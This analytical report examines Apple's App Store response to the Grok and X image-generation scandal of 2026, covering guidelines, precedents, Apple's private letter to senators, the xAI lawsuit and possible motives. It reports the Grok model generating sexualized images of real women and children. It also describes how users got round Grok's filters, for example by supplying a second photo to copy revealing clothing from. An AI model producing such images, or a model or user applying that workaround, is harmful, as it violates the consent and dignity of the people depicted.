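Guideline 5 requires apps to comply with the law everywhere they are available. Apple also rejects apps that "solicit, promote or encourage criminal or clearly reckless behaviour." In extreme cases, such as apps that facilitate the exploitation of children, it says it will notify the authorities.

The sexualized images of children were the strongest grounds for finding a violation of this rule, and there was evidence of them from both the Grok app and X. Whether a picture of a child in swimwear counts as CSAM depends on the picture and the country, and laws on images of adults vary more. The senators wrote only that the images were "likely illegal."

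It is also unclear when a user's crime counts as a violation by the app. People commit crimes through email and messaging apps, and Apple does not treat each crime as a breach by the developer. This defense was much weaker for X and xAI than for an email provider, because their software made the pictures. Still, regulators were only beginning to investigate in early January, so Apple would have had to reach its own legal conclusion.

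Apple could have reached a different conclusion for each country, because compliance with the guideline depends on location and the App Store has separate national storefronts. It could have withdrawn Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia, whose governments had blocked it, and kept it elsewhere while examining the law.

### Removal or a chance to fix the problem

The guidelines allow Apple to remove an app that breaks the rules but do not require it to, though critics often wrote as if removal were automatic. Apps covered by the "primarily" clause "may be removed without notice," which leaves the choice to Apple. The guidelines state no penalty for failing to filter content or answer complaints. Under 4.7, software that breaks the rules "will lead to the rejection of your app," which stops a submission but does not necessarily remove the version already in the store.

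Apple's procedures also let developers fix violations. Developers can discuss a rejection with App Review and appeal it. Even a developer whose account Apple has terminated can submit a written plan for improvements and return once Apple has confirmed the changes. Asking X and xAI to fix their apps was therefore an ordinary use of the rules. But the guidelines set no deadline, so an app that breaks them can remain available as long as Apple allows.

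### The undressing apps of April 2024

Apple had dealt with AI undressing apps before. On April 22, 2024, the technology news site 404 Media reported that Instagram was running ads for services that made nonconsensual nude images. Three of the advertised services were iPhone apps. According to AppleInsider, the apps offered to put people's faces on adult images or used the word "Undress" in their marketing.

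Apple did not answer 404 Media's questions before publication. Afterwards it asked for more information, and on Tuesday it said it had removed all three apps. It acted only after the reporters sent links to the apps and their ads, which 404 Media took as a sign that Apple could not find the violations itself. PetaPixel's *Apple Battles AI Deepfake Apps But the War Looks Unwinnable* (2024) reached the same conclusion.

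Apple thus took about a day to remove the three small apps once the press had identified them. In January 2026 reporters again found the violation, this time on a vastly larger scale, but Apple removed nothing. The best argument for treating the cases differently is that the small apps advertised undressing as their purpose, so the "primarily" clause easily covered them, and removing that feature would have left little of the product. X and Grok had many other uses. That explains why Apple might have treated them differently at first, but it is a weaker reason for leaving the Grok app in the store while it still made the same kind of picture.

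### ICEBlock and the meaning of "harm"

Critics cited the removal of ICEBlock more often than any other precedent. The app let people anonymously mark where they had seen agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports immigrants. Other users within five miles could see a sighting for four hours. Apple had approved the app in April 2025, according to a February letter to Attorney General Pam Bondi from the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee (Raskin, 2026).

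Trump administration officials publicly attacked ICEBlock from June 30, after CNN profiled its developer, Joshua Aaron. The app stayed in the App Store for three more months and passed a million users. On October 2, the Justice Department asked Apple to remove it, and Apple did so within hours. Bondi said the app was "designed to put ICE agents at risk just for doing their jobs." She also claimed that people had used it to organize attacks, but AppleInsider's *Capitol Hill probe spotlights claims Apple and Google were pushed to block* noted that no evidence of such attacks had surfaced.

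Apple said publicly that law enforcement had told it about "safety risks" (Welch and Strohm, 2025, *Apple Pulls ICE-Tracking Apps on Justice Department’s Urging*). It was more specific in its email to Aaron, writing that "upon re-evaluation" ICEBlock broke guideline 1.1.1 because its purpose was to provide officers' locations, which others could use to harm them (404 Media, *ICEBlock Owner After Apple Removes App*).

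Guideline 1.1.1 bans "defamatory, discriminatory, or mean-spirited content," particularly if it is likely to "humiliate, intimidate, or harm a targeted individual or group." Its examples include religion, race and sexual orientation, and many people therefore objected that it did not protect government agents. Tsai, in *DEICER Removed From the App Store*, answered that the rule also covers "other targeted groups" and is not limited to minorities. That reading is fair, but marking a location on a map is hard to describe as mean-spirited. Guideline 1.4.4 lets apps show drunk-driving checkpoints only if the police have published them, but Apple had no equivalent rule for immigration agents.

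Grok's images clearly broke guideline 1.1.1 if it is read as broadly as Apple read it against ICEBlock. They targeted identifiable women, often to humiliate them. iDrop News argued that Apple had set a very low threshold for harm with ICEBlock and that Grok's conduct was far worse.

Apple could reply that xAI could add filters to Grok, while ICEBlock could not comply without losing its only function. Apple has treated other general-purpose apps the same way. In a second letter to Tim Cook, sent in June, Raskin (2026) pointed out that Waze and Apple's own Maps remained available even though they let drivers report police. But this defense fails for Eyes Up, an archive of videos of ICE operations that Apple removed in the same month as ICEBlock. According to the *Rosado v. Bondi Complaint* (2026), moderators checked every video before it appeared, by which time the agents would have left. Apple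 had reviewed the app in August, knowing what it was for, and later removed it under 1.1.1 as well.

Apple's process differed even more than its reading of the rule. Raskin wrote that App Review had asked several of these developers to change their apps to protect users' privacy before approving the apps. When the government objected, Apple gave ICEBlock no comparable chance to make changes. All but one of the developers appealed, and none succeeded.

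The removal of ICEBlock is nevertheless a poor standard to hold Apple to. In April 2026, a federal judge found that the makers of Eyes Up and of a Facebook group were likely to prove that the government had unlawfully coerced Apple and Facebook. Goldman (2026) explained in *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives* that the judge could not order Apple to restore the app, because Apple makes its own editorial choices about what to carry. If Apple removed these apps out of fear of prosecutors, the removals show how quickly it can act and how far it will stretch guideline 1.1.1. They do not show that such a broad reading is correct, and the case against Grok does not depend on it.

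### Large and small developers

Phil Schiller, who runs the App Store, once said that it had "one set of rules for everybody," and Raskin quoted this line to Cook. heise online's *Grok allegedly close to App Store expulsion* reported that critics believed Apple would have enforced the rules more consistently against a lone developer or a start-up, and noted that Meta's apps had earlier raised the same suspicion.

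Posts by small developers on Apple's own forum offer some support. In *I would like advice on how to address Guideline 1.1*, the maker of an AI fashion app said Apple had rejected it under 1.1 for "simulating outfit try-ons and styling." The app told users to upload only photos of themselves and banned pictures of other people, celebrities and minors. Grok, by contrast, changed people's clothes in images without their consent. In *Pending Termination under Section 3.2(f)*, the developer of an AI photo editor called PhotoMagic said a notice dated January 25, 2026 threatened to end its account for repeated violations "in an attempt to evade the review process." The developer's own audit had found templates with themes such as "kiss" and "hug."

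These are the developers' own accounts, and neither case matches Grok's exactly. Apple accused PhotoMagic of trying to deceive its reviewers, which is grounds for expulsion under the guidelines. Apple rejected the fashion app, as it later rejected a Grok update, but rejection keeps a new app out of the store altogether, while an established app can keep serving its existing version and gaining users. Established apps therefore have an advantage even if reviewers apply the same standard to new ones.

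Apple has removed a large app before. It temporarily pulled Tumblr, a blogging network, over CSAM, as 9to5Mac recalled. Like X, Tumblr was a general-purpose service with many lawful uses, which makes it a closer precedent than the undressing apps or ICEBlock. The senators were asking for the same kind of temporary removal.

### Apple's own finding

In a letter to the three senators dated January 30, which became public in April, Apple said it had found that both apps violated its guidelines. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) reported that Apple had demanded a content moderation plan from the developers. Apple later judged that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but that the Grok app "remained out of compliance."

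That finding settles the critics' central claim, which matters most for X because the wording of the rules left more room for argument about that app. It is less clear which rules Apple applied. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* connected the finding to the ban on offensive content in 1.1, while the demand for better moderation resembles the duties in 1.2. Apple probably did not rely on the "primarily" clause, because apps covered by that clause are not allowed in the store at all, and a moderation plan would be a strange remedy. Under either 1.1 or 1.2, Apple could have removed both apps at once or let their owners fix them.

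## What did the April 2026 reports reveal, and how did they change the account of Apple's role?

NBC News reported on April 14, 2026, that Apple had answered the three senators in a private letter. Apple told them that it had found both X and Grok in violation of its guidelines, had rejected updates to the Grok app and had warned that it could remove the app from the App Store. Until the report, critics could see only that both apps were still available and that Apple would not comment.

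The Next Web and Leeman's *Apple Threatened to Drop Elon Musk's Grok From App Store* both date the letter to January 30, a week after the senators' deadline. Both relied on NBC's report, so they don't independently confirm the date, but no other account gives a different one. Apple and the senators then kept the letter private for more than ten weeks. Throughout that time the senators, who had been among Apple's most prominent critics, knew its side of the story.

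### Two rejections and one warning

The fullest account of the letter outside NBC is 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store*. It gives this sequence:

1. After receiving complaints and seeing news coverage, Apple contacted the teams behind X and Grok. It found both apps in violation and told the developers to draw up a plan for better content moderation.
2. The company submitted an update of the Grok app. Apple rejected it because the changes were too limited.
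3. The company submitted revised versions of both apps. Apple accepted X, rejected Grok again and warned that it could remove the Grok app unless the developer made further changes.
4. After more discussion and more changes, Apple approved a later version of Grok.

Other outlets disagree about how many times Apple rejected Grok. MacRumors described one inadequate fix, followed by a warning, more discussion and approval. AppleInsider also mentioned a single rejected update. The Next Web reported one rejection in its summary and two in the article itself.

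Apple rejected the Grok app at least twice, and the version it approved was at least the third. In Apple's account, the passage that contains the warning begins, "Apple reviewed the next submissions made by the developers," so Apple had already reviewed at least one earlier submission. The earlier rejected update was for Grok, and in the later round Apple accepted X but "rejected the Grok submission." Apple may have rejected other versions too, since its phrase "further engagement" could cover several more rounds.

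The same passage shows that the warning was limited. Apple attached it to the second Grok rejection and wrote that the app "could be removed," without naming a deadline. Apple had already accepted the new version of X by then, so only the Grok app was at risk. However, heise online described an ultimatum to both companies, and Social Media Today wrote that a ban could have sunk X's future prospects.

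Apple also wrote that X had "substantially resolved its violations," but only that Grok had "substantially improved," which leaves open whether Grok still broke a rule. Leeman wrote that Grok "found itself in compliance" after its last changes, which is more than Apple told the senators.

### What Apple left out

The reports contain no date for any step before January 30. Apple acted after seeing news coverage, which became heavy in the first days of January, so the whole exchange probably took four weeks at most. The reports don't establish whether Apple first contacted the developers before or after January 9, when the senators published their letter. Apple may already have been pressing the developers when it ignored Wired's questions on January 8, or the senators' public pressure may have prompted it to contact them.

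Conger and colleagues reported on January 22 that the Grok app still let users generate sexual content in private. If Apple objected to that content, it probably approved the app in the last eight days of January. But Apple may have objected to only some of it, in which case it could have approved the app earlier.

Apple also did not describe the changes it had demanded. AppleInsider pointed out that nobody outside the two companies knew what the "substantially improved" version did differently. Only heise online gave a hint, reporting that xAI had promised Apple restrictions on image editing and stronger access controls. Both promises resemble measures that xAI announced in January. "Access controls" could refer to a paywall, age checks or blocks in particular countries. Apple can't have required a paywall in the Grok app before approval, because xAI did not put the app's image tool behind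 a subscription until March, about seven weeks after Apple's letter.

The largest gap is whether Apple tested the new version itself. App Review employees could have typed requests into the app, or they could have read the moderation plan and accepted the developer's description of its filters. The method matters because Grok's answer often depended on how a user phrased a request. In Reuters' second test, which ended two days before Apple told the senators that the app had substantially improved, Grok still produced sexualized images in most attempts.

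Apple and Reuters could both have been right. None of the Reuters images was explicit, so reviewers who tested only for explicit material might have approved the same software. The reporters may also have used a different version from the one Apple approved. But if their results were typical of the approved app, Apple's standard allowed it to sexualize a photo of a clothed stranger most of the time when users worded requests as the reporters did.

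Everything known about the exchange comes from Apple, which had a reason to appear diligent because it was writing to lawmakers who had questioned its control of the App Store. The basic sequence is still credible. Giving three senators a false account would have been risky, and X and xAI had a motive to expose one. According to Leeman, they were suing Apple over what they called unfair delays in its review of Grok, which Apple denies. Neither X nor xAI is known to have disputed the rejections or the warning after NBC reported them.

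### Which criticisms the letter answered

The letter shows that Apple did act, by refusing two versions of the Grok app. Commentators who took its apparent inaction in January for cowardice did not know about these refusals. heise online wrote that the letter countered the impression that Apple had been inactive. iDrop News called Apple's response "rather timid" but accepted that it "didn't turn an entirely blind eye."

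Apple's silence is a separate complaint. heise online remarked that none of this had been noticeable to the public. In The Verge's *Apple Threatened to Remove Grok AI App*, Hart also stressed that Apple had made its threat quietly while people were publicly criticizing its handling of the crisis. Because Apple kept quiet, parents who saw Grok near the top of the App Store's charts could not know that Apple considered the app in breach of its rules, and other developers of image generators could not learn what Apple required of them. Women whose pictures had been altered had no sign that their complaints to Apple had led to anything.

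Apple does sometimes explain its enforcement. In November 2026, Wyden, Markey and Luján wrote to it about undressing apps that researchers had found in the App Store. Apple replied with a public statement that it prohibited such apps and had removed 28 of those in the researchers' report before receiving it, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple responds to U.S. senators over ‘nudify’ apps on the App Store* (2026). Apple could have made a similarly brief statement about Grok in January without disclosing the details of its talks with xAI, though unlike in November, it had no removals to announce.

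The letter strengthens the complaint about continued availability because it shows that Apple kept offering the Grok app after finding it in violation, even after two attempted fixes had failed. Before April, a defender of Apple could have argued that the company had reviewed X and Grok and thought they followed the rules. MacTech (2026) commented, "Sadly, the tech giant didn't remove the app." The technology journalist Casey Newton asked why Apple had not acted on its threat.

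Apple's letter contains a formal answer to Newton, which is that the threat was conditional and xAI then made changes that Apple accepted. That explains why Apple kept the app in the store after approving the later version, but not why the app stayed available until then.

Rejecting an update that fixes a problem also leaves the old version in the store. If the rejected Grok updates contained new safeguards, users went without them until Apple approved a later version. If xAI instead put the safeguards on its own servers, they could have taken effect whatever Apple decided. Either way, the rejection itself did not stop anyone from making an image, so its value lay in the pressure it put on xAI.

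The charge that Apple treated Musk's companies leniently also remained credible, though some critics overstated it. AppleInsider wrote that Apple would have removed any other developer's app "without question" in such a case, and that it had made "a conscious choice" to let X and Grok keep operating. In the most popular comment under MacRumors' report, a reader argued that Apple would have removed a small developer's app first and asked for the fix afterwards. Another reader contrasted the private warning with Apple's immediate removal of Fortnite.

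AppleInsider's "without question" is too strong, because Apple's procedures give many developers a chance to correct a violation. The letter does confirm AppleInsider's other claim, that Apple deliberately left the Grok app in the store, since Apple knew about the problem and had found a violation. The letter does not establish that Apple did so because of who owned the app. Showing that would require comparable cases, and the best one, Apple's temporary removal of Tumblr, suggests that a large app could not always count on staying available while its developer fixed a violation.

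X responded to NBC's report with a statement on its own network, which MacRumors printed in full. X wrote that it and xAI "strictly prohibit users from generating non-consensual explicit deepfakes" and from using their tools to undress real people. It listed xAI's safeguards as continuous monitoring of public use, real-time analysis of attempts to get around the rules, frequent model updates and filters on requests. X did not mention Apple. As in January, it emphasized what users were forbidden to do, but this time it also described what xAI did to control the model.

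The disclosure did not satisfy Apple's earlier critics. In the November press release from Senator Ron Wyden's office, *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of 'Nudify' Apps* (2026), the senators recalled their concern about "X and Grok remaining available" but did not mention Apple's warning to xAI. On December 3, in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (2026), Jenna Sherman, campaign director of UltraViolet, still counted Grok among the undressing apps that Apple and Google hosted and faulted both companies for continuing to offer it.

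### Did Apple cause xAI's changes?

MacRumors drew the conclusion most flattering to Apple from the letter, writing that the company "was in fact the instigator of the changes" to Grok. 9to5Mac more cautiously wrote that the new details helped explain the confusing series of restrictions xAI had announced in January, and The Next Web took a similar view. That explanation requires only that Apple was one source of pressure, while calling Apple the instigator implies that it acted first or was at least the main reason xAI changed course.

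Apple's warning cannot have prompted X's fixes, because Apple issued it after reviewing a version of X that had already substantially resolved its violations. This contradicts Social Media Today's guess that Musk "must have got the call from Apple" in mid-January about a possible ban, and that X then limited Grok's ability to undress people. Apple could have prompted the fixes only through its original demand for a plan or its first rejection, and the dates of both are unknown.

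Governments were pressing X before xAI imposed its first restriction on January 9. French ministers reported Grok to prosecutors on January 2. The next day, Malaysia's communications regulator said it was investigating and would summon a representative of X, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2026). In Brazil, the lawmaker Erika Hilton reported X and Grok to the federal public prosecutor and the data protection authority, and wanted X's AI functions switched off during any investigation. Britain's regulator contacted X on January 5.

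That restriction, which limited the Grok account's images to paying subscribers, fits poorly with Apple's demands, because Apple's rules on offensive content make no exception for paying customers. It quickly reduced the number of images while keeping the feature available and bringing in revenue, which looks more like an attempt to calm a public scandal than the result of a negotiation with App Review.

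The second restriction, on January 14, had two parts. One banned using the Grok account to edit real people into revealing clothing and applied in every country, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article published by the education company DeepLearning.AI. The other blocked generating pictures of people in bikinis and similar clothing, but only where such pictures were illegal.

That block applied only in certain countries, which is consistent with X worrying mainly about regulators. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and Britain had opened a formal investigation. Apple also requires apps to obey local law, but its ban on offensive content applies everywhere, so a block limited to certain countries would not have met that rule. The worldwide ban on edits is harder to attribute to any one government because it also covered places where nobody had threatened X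 with a penalty. Apple's private demand or the bad publicity could explain it.

Governments can also point to commitments they obtained. The Philippines lifted a brief block on January 21 after xAI promised to remove certain tools, and Malaysia lifted its block two days later after X added safety measures. The date, penalty and concession are public in both cases, but only the penalty is public in Apple's case.

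The evidence that Apple influenced the developer is strongest for the last changes to the Grok app in January. Apple told the developer that X had passed its review but Grok had not, and the developer then changed Grok. No other organization is known to have distinguished between the two apps in this way at the time. However, the developer may have made its concessions to the Philippines and Malaysia in the same days, so pressure from those countries could also have contributed to the changes.

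Comparing the Grok app with the Grok website could separate these causes. Apple could threaten the app but had no power over the website, while a government could block both. If xAI had tightened only the app, Apple's warning would be the likely reason. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* described the closest thing to such a comparison, a test by a reporter for The Verge. The reporter uploaded photos of himself and asked Grok to remove his clothing. It did so for free in the Grok app, in the chatbot on X and on the website, which did not require an account.

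The test took place after X's January 14 announcement and before the March paywall, so it may have come before or after Apple's approval. It also used images of only one man. Still, it showed the same failure on all three routes and no sign that Apple had gotten xAI to hold the app to a stricter standard than its website.

iDrop News offered an explanation that credits neither Apple nor governments: the flood had slowed mainly because the novelty had worn off. Boredom probably did reduce the number of requests over the following months. It is less convincing for January, when AI Forensics also measured a steep drop in the share of images showing minimal attire. The end of a fad can quickly reduce the number of images, but it would not by itself change their content so sharply.

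Publicity probably worked partly by prompting Apple and regulators to act. Apple told the senators that it contacted the developers because of complaints and news coverage, and regulators also cited public complaints. It is therefore hard to call Apple the instigator, since reporters and victims had already exposed the scandal and governments were already pressing X. Apple most likely added to that pressure in early January and had more influence on the Grok app at the end of the month, after the wider outcry had produced its main concessions.

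### What Grok produced after Apple's approval

On the day it revealed the letter, NBC published an investigation of Grok's current output. Over the previous month, its reporters had found dozens of AI-generated sexual images and videos of real people posted publicly on X. The volume had fallen significantly since January. Many of the women shown were pop stars or actors, according to Social Media Today, and Grok had put them in towels, sports bras, tight Spider-Woman outfits or bunny costumes.

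Some of the worst output seems to have stopped. iDrop News reported that Grok no longer appeared to comply with direct requests to make someone nude, and that none of the recent material NBC saw included obvious photos of children. X had also added a setting that let users block Grok from editing the photos they posted, but it protects only X users who know about it, and someone else can still upload their picture separately.

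The remaining users had changed their methods. Some asked for clothes that the restrictions didn't cover, rather than lingerie or a bikini. Others gave Grok a photograph of an ordinary woman and one of a lingerie model or porn performer, and asked it to swap the clothing. The second method is hard to block with a list of forbidden words because the revealing clothing is shown in the other photograph and doesn't have to be named in the request.

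These findings raise doubts about Apple's verdict on X in particular, because NBC found the images on X, whose violations Apple had judged "substantially resolved," and not in the Grok app, which had given Apple more trouble. "Substantially" allows for some failures, and dozens of examples in a month are very few compared with the millions from January. But the reporters gathered examples without trying to count every image, so their total is a minimum and can't show how much the abuse had fallen. It also excludes anything that people made privately in the Grok app.

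In June, Wired found sexual deepfakes of famous women, including Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, on the Grok website, the part of xAI's service furthest from Apple's control. It also found links to such material on X. xAI and X did not answer Wired's questions, but the images and videos soon disappeared from the website and X took down the links, according to IBTimes UK. The discovery shows that xAI was still hosting the material in June, but it does not by itself establish when people made it, so some of the images could date from before Apple's approval.

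The removals also suggest that press inquiries can prompt xAI to act. The company removed particular images after reporters asked about them, without any known threat from Apple or a government. X had told the public in April that xAI continuously monitored Grok's public use, yet this material stayed online until Wired asked about it.

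## Why did Apple warn in private and leave both apps in the store?

Apple has never publicly explained why it dealt with Grok through private warnings, or why it kept both apps available in the meantime. The proposed reasons, which could all be true at once, are ordinary App Review procedure, the lawsuit Musk's companies were pursuing against Apple, fear of the Trump administration, and money. No internal Apple document about the decision is public, so all four are inferences from what Apple did and what it stood to lose.

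### Ordinary procedure

The simplest explanation is that Apple did what it usually does. App Review rejects submissions constantly but seldom removes an app over its content. Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* gives these figures for the year before the crisis:

| Apple's count for 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Apps in the store | 2,172,472 |
| Submissions reviewed | 9,100,620 |
| Submissions rejected | 2,093,244 |
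| Submissions rejected on safety grounds | 151,159 |
| Submissions approved after rejection | 387,087 |
| Apps removed | 166,899 |
| Removals for fraud | 90,608 |
| Removals under the design rules, in a cleanup of outdated apps | 72,271 |
| Removals under guideline 1.1.4 (sexual and pornographic content) | 360 |
| Removals under guideline 1.2 (user-generated content) | 241 |

Apple reviewed about 25,000 submissions a day and rejected 23 percent of them. It removed one app for every 13 in the store, but nearly all of these removals were for fraud or part of the cleanup. Apple removed only 601 apps all year under the two guidelines closest to Grok's case, and it rejected about 250 times as many submissions on safety grounds.

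Grok's rejections and later approval fit this pattern. Apple also lists "repeated violations of App Store policy" among its reasons for removing apps, which suggests that a first violation often leads to a milder response. Routine could also explain why Apple kept quiet about Grok at first, since it rejects about two million submissions a year and does not announce each one.

However, these figures mostly describe a different situation. Most rejections in 2025 involved the performance rules, and many submissions were for apps not yet in the store. Grok was already in the store, and Apple had found that it broke the rules. Testing this explanation properly would require knowing how often Apple finds a serious violation in an available app and leaves the app up while the developer works on a fix. Apple does not publish that number or count its warnings.

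Apple's usual procedure therefore explains why it asked for a fix, but not why it left the Grok app available after rejecting it a second time. Nor does it explain Apple's public silence after three senators publicly asked what it was doing. Their request gave Apple a reason to depart from its routine, but it chose to answer them privately.

### The lawsuit by X and xAI

Musk was already fighting Apple over Grok's place in the App Store. On August 11, 2025, he complained on X that Apple had left both apps out of "Must Have," its list of recommended apps. "Are you playing politics?" he asked, according to Fortune's *Musk says he’s suing Apple for not featuring X and Grok* (2025). He also claimed that Apple made it impossible for any AI company except OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to reach first place in the store, and threatened immediate legal action. Apple replied that the store was "designed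 to be fair and free of bias."

Musk's claim about first place in the App Store was weak. Smith (2025) pointed out in *Apple has a new AI problem* that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek had topped the App Store in January 2025, months after Apple announced its partnership with OpenAI. Grok was in sixth place when Musk complained.

X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in a federal court in Texas later that month. The suit focused more on Apple's partnership with OpenAI than on the rankings. Apple had built ChatGPT into the iPhone's operating system, and X and xAI alleged that it had done this for no other chatbot, shutting out Grok and other rivals. They accused Apple and OpenAI of conspiring to monopolize the markets for smartphones and AI chatbots, and sought billions of dollars in damages. Apple and OpenAI denied the claims and said their arrangement was never exclusive (Constantin, 2026, *xAI dismisses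 its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*).

The case was active throughout the Grok crisis. Judge Mark Pittman had refused to dismiss it on November 13, but stressed that he was not ruling on its merits (BNN Bloomberg, 2025). He had scheduled the trial for October 2026, according to MLex's *X Corp. suit against Apple over anticompetitive agreements* (2025). On January 5, at the height of the surge, X and xAI asked the court to make OpenAI hand over its source code. A magistrate judge denied that request on January 22. The US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2026) noted that the case was less than five months old but had more than 135 docket entries and "countless discovery disputes," which are fights over what evidence each side must give the other.

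Removing the Grok app in these weeks would have carried three legal risks for Apple:

- X and xAI could have presented the removal as one more step to shut out a rival of Apple's partner. The timing would have helped them, because Apple announced in January that Google's Gemini would power a new version of its assistant, Siri.
- They could have claimed larger damages. Sales that Grok lost because Apple did not build it into the iPhone are hard to estimate, while sales lost after a removal would have a clear date and cause.
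- They could have asked the judge to order Apple to restore the apps, which would have forced Apple to defend its decision within days.

X was also a plaintiff, so much of this applied to removing X. In Pixel Envy, Heer had imagined legal caution as Apple's best excuse, and these risks make that excuse somewhat more plausible. There is no public evidence that Apple's lawyers advised such caution, but it would have been ordinary advice to a company in Apple's position.

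Apple would also have had a good defense in court. It could have cited its published rules, the researchers' image counts and the governments that had blocked Grok. A jury might well have accepted that Apple acted because of the images. The lawsuit made removing the apps riskier and more expensive but did not rule it out.

The lawsuit did not stop Apple from acting against Grok either. Apple rejected the app at least twice, even though X and xAI were already complaining that it unfairly delayed Grok's reviews and could use each rejection as evidence. Legal caution explains Apple's gradual approach better than it would explain inaction. If the dispute reached a jury, Apple would benefit from a record showing that it had stated its objections, given xAI chances to comply and accepted X once X had improved.

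Google also kept both apps in its store and stayed silent in January, although X and xAI had not named it as a defendant in their lawsuit. Something other than the lawsuit must explain Google's choice, and the same reason may have been enough for Apple. The comparison is imperfect because Google makes Gemini, a direct competitor of Grok, and had its own reasons to avoid looking anticompetitive.

The suit against Apple ended after X and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) moved to drop their claims on September 14, 2026, without giving a reason, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI Resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026). They kept their claims against OpenAI. OpenAI then demanded to see the settlement, arguing that its terms might undermine the remaining case, and the judge ordered the companies to show it to him privately, according to Law360's *SpaceXAI, Apple Must Show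 Texas Judge Antitrust Deal Terms*. The court found the agreement irrelevant to the claims against OpenAI and kept it confidential, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*. A jury in Fort Worth will hear the case against OpenAI alone in March 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), a Chinese article based on Reuters reporting.

If the lawsuit had been Apple's main reason for restraint, Apple might have become stricter once it ended. Apple is not known to have taken any new action against Grok since September, although the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that month that Grok was still generating banned content. This is only weak evidence against the legal explanation, because Apple had approved a revised Grok app in January and the secret settlement might include terms on how Apple treats Musk's apps.

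### Fear of the Trump administration

Lopatto attributed Apple's conduct to fear of Musk, while Gruber attributed it to fear of President Trump. Musk had ties to the administration. A photograph with Smith's article shows Musk at a White House cabinet meeting in March 2025, although he no longer had a government job by January 2026.

Apple also had practical reasons to stay on good terms with the president, one of which involved the App Store. A federal law had barred Apple from distributing 39 apps made by ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, in the United States. Apple restored them on February 13, 2025, citing an executive order. Congress had not repealed the law, so for a time Apple relied on the president's order to carry some of the most popular apps in its store.

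Apple's removal of ICEBlock within hours of a Justice Department request is the best evidence that it gives way to this administration. ICEBlock is not among the 39 apps that Apple's transparency report counts as removed in the United States in 2025 because of government demands, all of which are ByteDance apps. Apple apparently classified the ICEBlock removal as enforcement of its own guidelines. Outsiders therefore can't use the count to measure political pressure, since it can leave out removals that follow informal requests from officials.

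But the government asked Apple to remove ICEBlock, and Apple did. Nobody has reported that the administration asked Apple to keep Grok or X, or threatened it over them. For the political explanation to hold, Apple must have anticipated a threat that no official is known to have made. Companies sometimes act on such expectations, but doing so leaves little evidence.

Apple's private conduct also suggests that it wasn't too frightened to confront Musk. It rejected Grok even though he could have made the rejections public at any time and called them political, as he had when Apple merely failed to recommend his apps. Fear of the administration therefore explains Apple's secrecy better than it explains how long Grok remained in the store.

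Apple may have had a less dramatic reason for secrecy than the one Gruber suggests. The senators demanding removal were all Democrats, and if Apple had announced a ban days after their letter, Musk's supporters could have accused it of taking orders from one party. Apple might have wanted to avoid that accusation whoever was president. Both explanations fit what Apple did, and the evidence now public doesn't show which is right.

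### The money Apple earned from Grok

The accusation that Apple profited from Grok is literally true. In an estimate published by the Wall Street Journal, the analysis firm AppMagic put App Store fees from generative AI apps at nearly $900 million in 2025. MacRumors' *Apple Made Nearly $900 Million From Generative AI Apps Last Year* (2026) reports that ChatGPT accounted for about 75 percent of the fees and Grok for 5 percent.

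Five percent of $900 million would put Grok's annual fees to Apple at about $45 million. Apple charges a commission of up to 30 percent, so Grok's customers must have spent at least $150 million through the app for Apple to earn that much. MacRumors put Google's payments to Apple for being the iPhone's default search engine at around $20 billion a year, or about $55 million a day, which is more than Grok's fees for the whole year.

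The senators also asked only for a temporary removal. At the 2025 rate, a month without the Grok app would have cost Apple less than $4 million, even if every subscriber had stopped paying.

The $45 million figure may understate what was at stake, for two reasons. AppMagic's estimate covers AI apps, so it probably leaves out subscriptions to X, which also gave people access to Grok. Grok's share of the chatbot app market was also rising rapidly, according to Apptopia data reported by Fortune (2026), while ChatGPT's had fallen from 69.1 percent in January 2025 to 45.3 percent a year later. But even if Grok's fees had tripled, they would have been less than 1 percent of Google's search payments.

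AI apps as a group matter more to Apple. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple made roughly $900M from generative AI apps in 2025*, Apple's monthly fees from them rose from about $35 million in January 2025 to $101 million in August, before falling along with ChatGPT downloads. The investor Charles Rinehart told the Journal that Apple could do well in the long term as "a toll road for providers of AI." Apple therefore has some interest in seeming predictable to chatbot makers, and a sudden removal might have worried them. But none of Grok's main rivals had a comparable scandal, so removing an app because it digitally undressed strangers would have given them little reason to fear for their own.

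Grok's fees are therefore the least convincing of the four explanations. They still matter to the ethical complaint, because Apple was earning money from an app it had privately found to violate its rules. A company can be at fault for taking such money even if the money did not influence its decision.

### Private and public enforcement

Whatever Apple's reasons were, warning in private had practical advantages. A developer can concede a point in private without appearing to have lost, which matters with an owner as combative as Musk. Removing an app can also lead to a long court fight, as Apple's removal of Fortnite did with Epic, in a case that lasted for years. Musk had threatened to sue over a list of recommended apps, so he would very likely have contested a removal. A private warning also lets Apple keep removal as a threat. Once it has removed an app, it can offer to restore it, but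 its only stronger threat is closing the developer's account.

The Grok case provides little evidence that quiet enforcement also works faster, as its supporters would expect it to. Apple's private talks and the public pressure overlapped in January, and neither produced a complete fix.

A clearer drawback of private enforcement is that nobody outside the two companies can check the result. In January, reporters and researchers were testing Grok almost daily. If Apple had said what it required, they could have compared the approved app with those requirements and told Apple where the app fell short. Women whose photographs had been altered could have sent in examples that Apple's reviewers might not have thought to try.

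A public decision might also have led other makers of image generators to add filters before Apple contacted them. Because Apple warned X in private, rivals could not tell whether it had given Grok more chances than it would give them.

Secrecy also hurts Apple. Musk's companies said Apple treated Grok too harshly, while critics said Apple was too lenient because of who owned the app. Apple could answer both accusations by showing how it had handled similar cases, but it publishes no such record. Lawmakers knew only slightly more than the public. The three senators received Apple's summary, but there is no sign that they saw xAI's moderation plan or any test results, and they could not have judged Apple's thoroughness from the summary alone.

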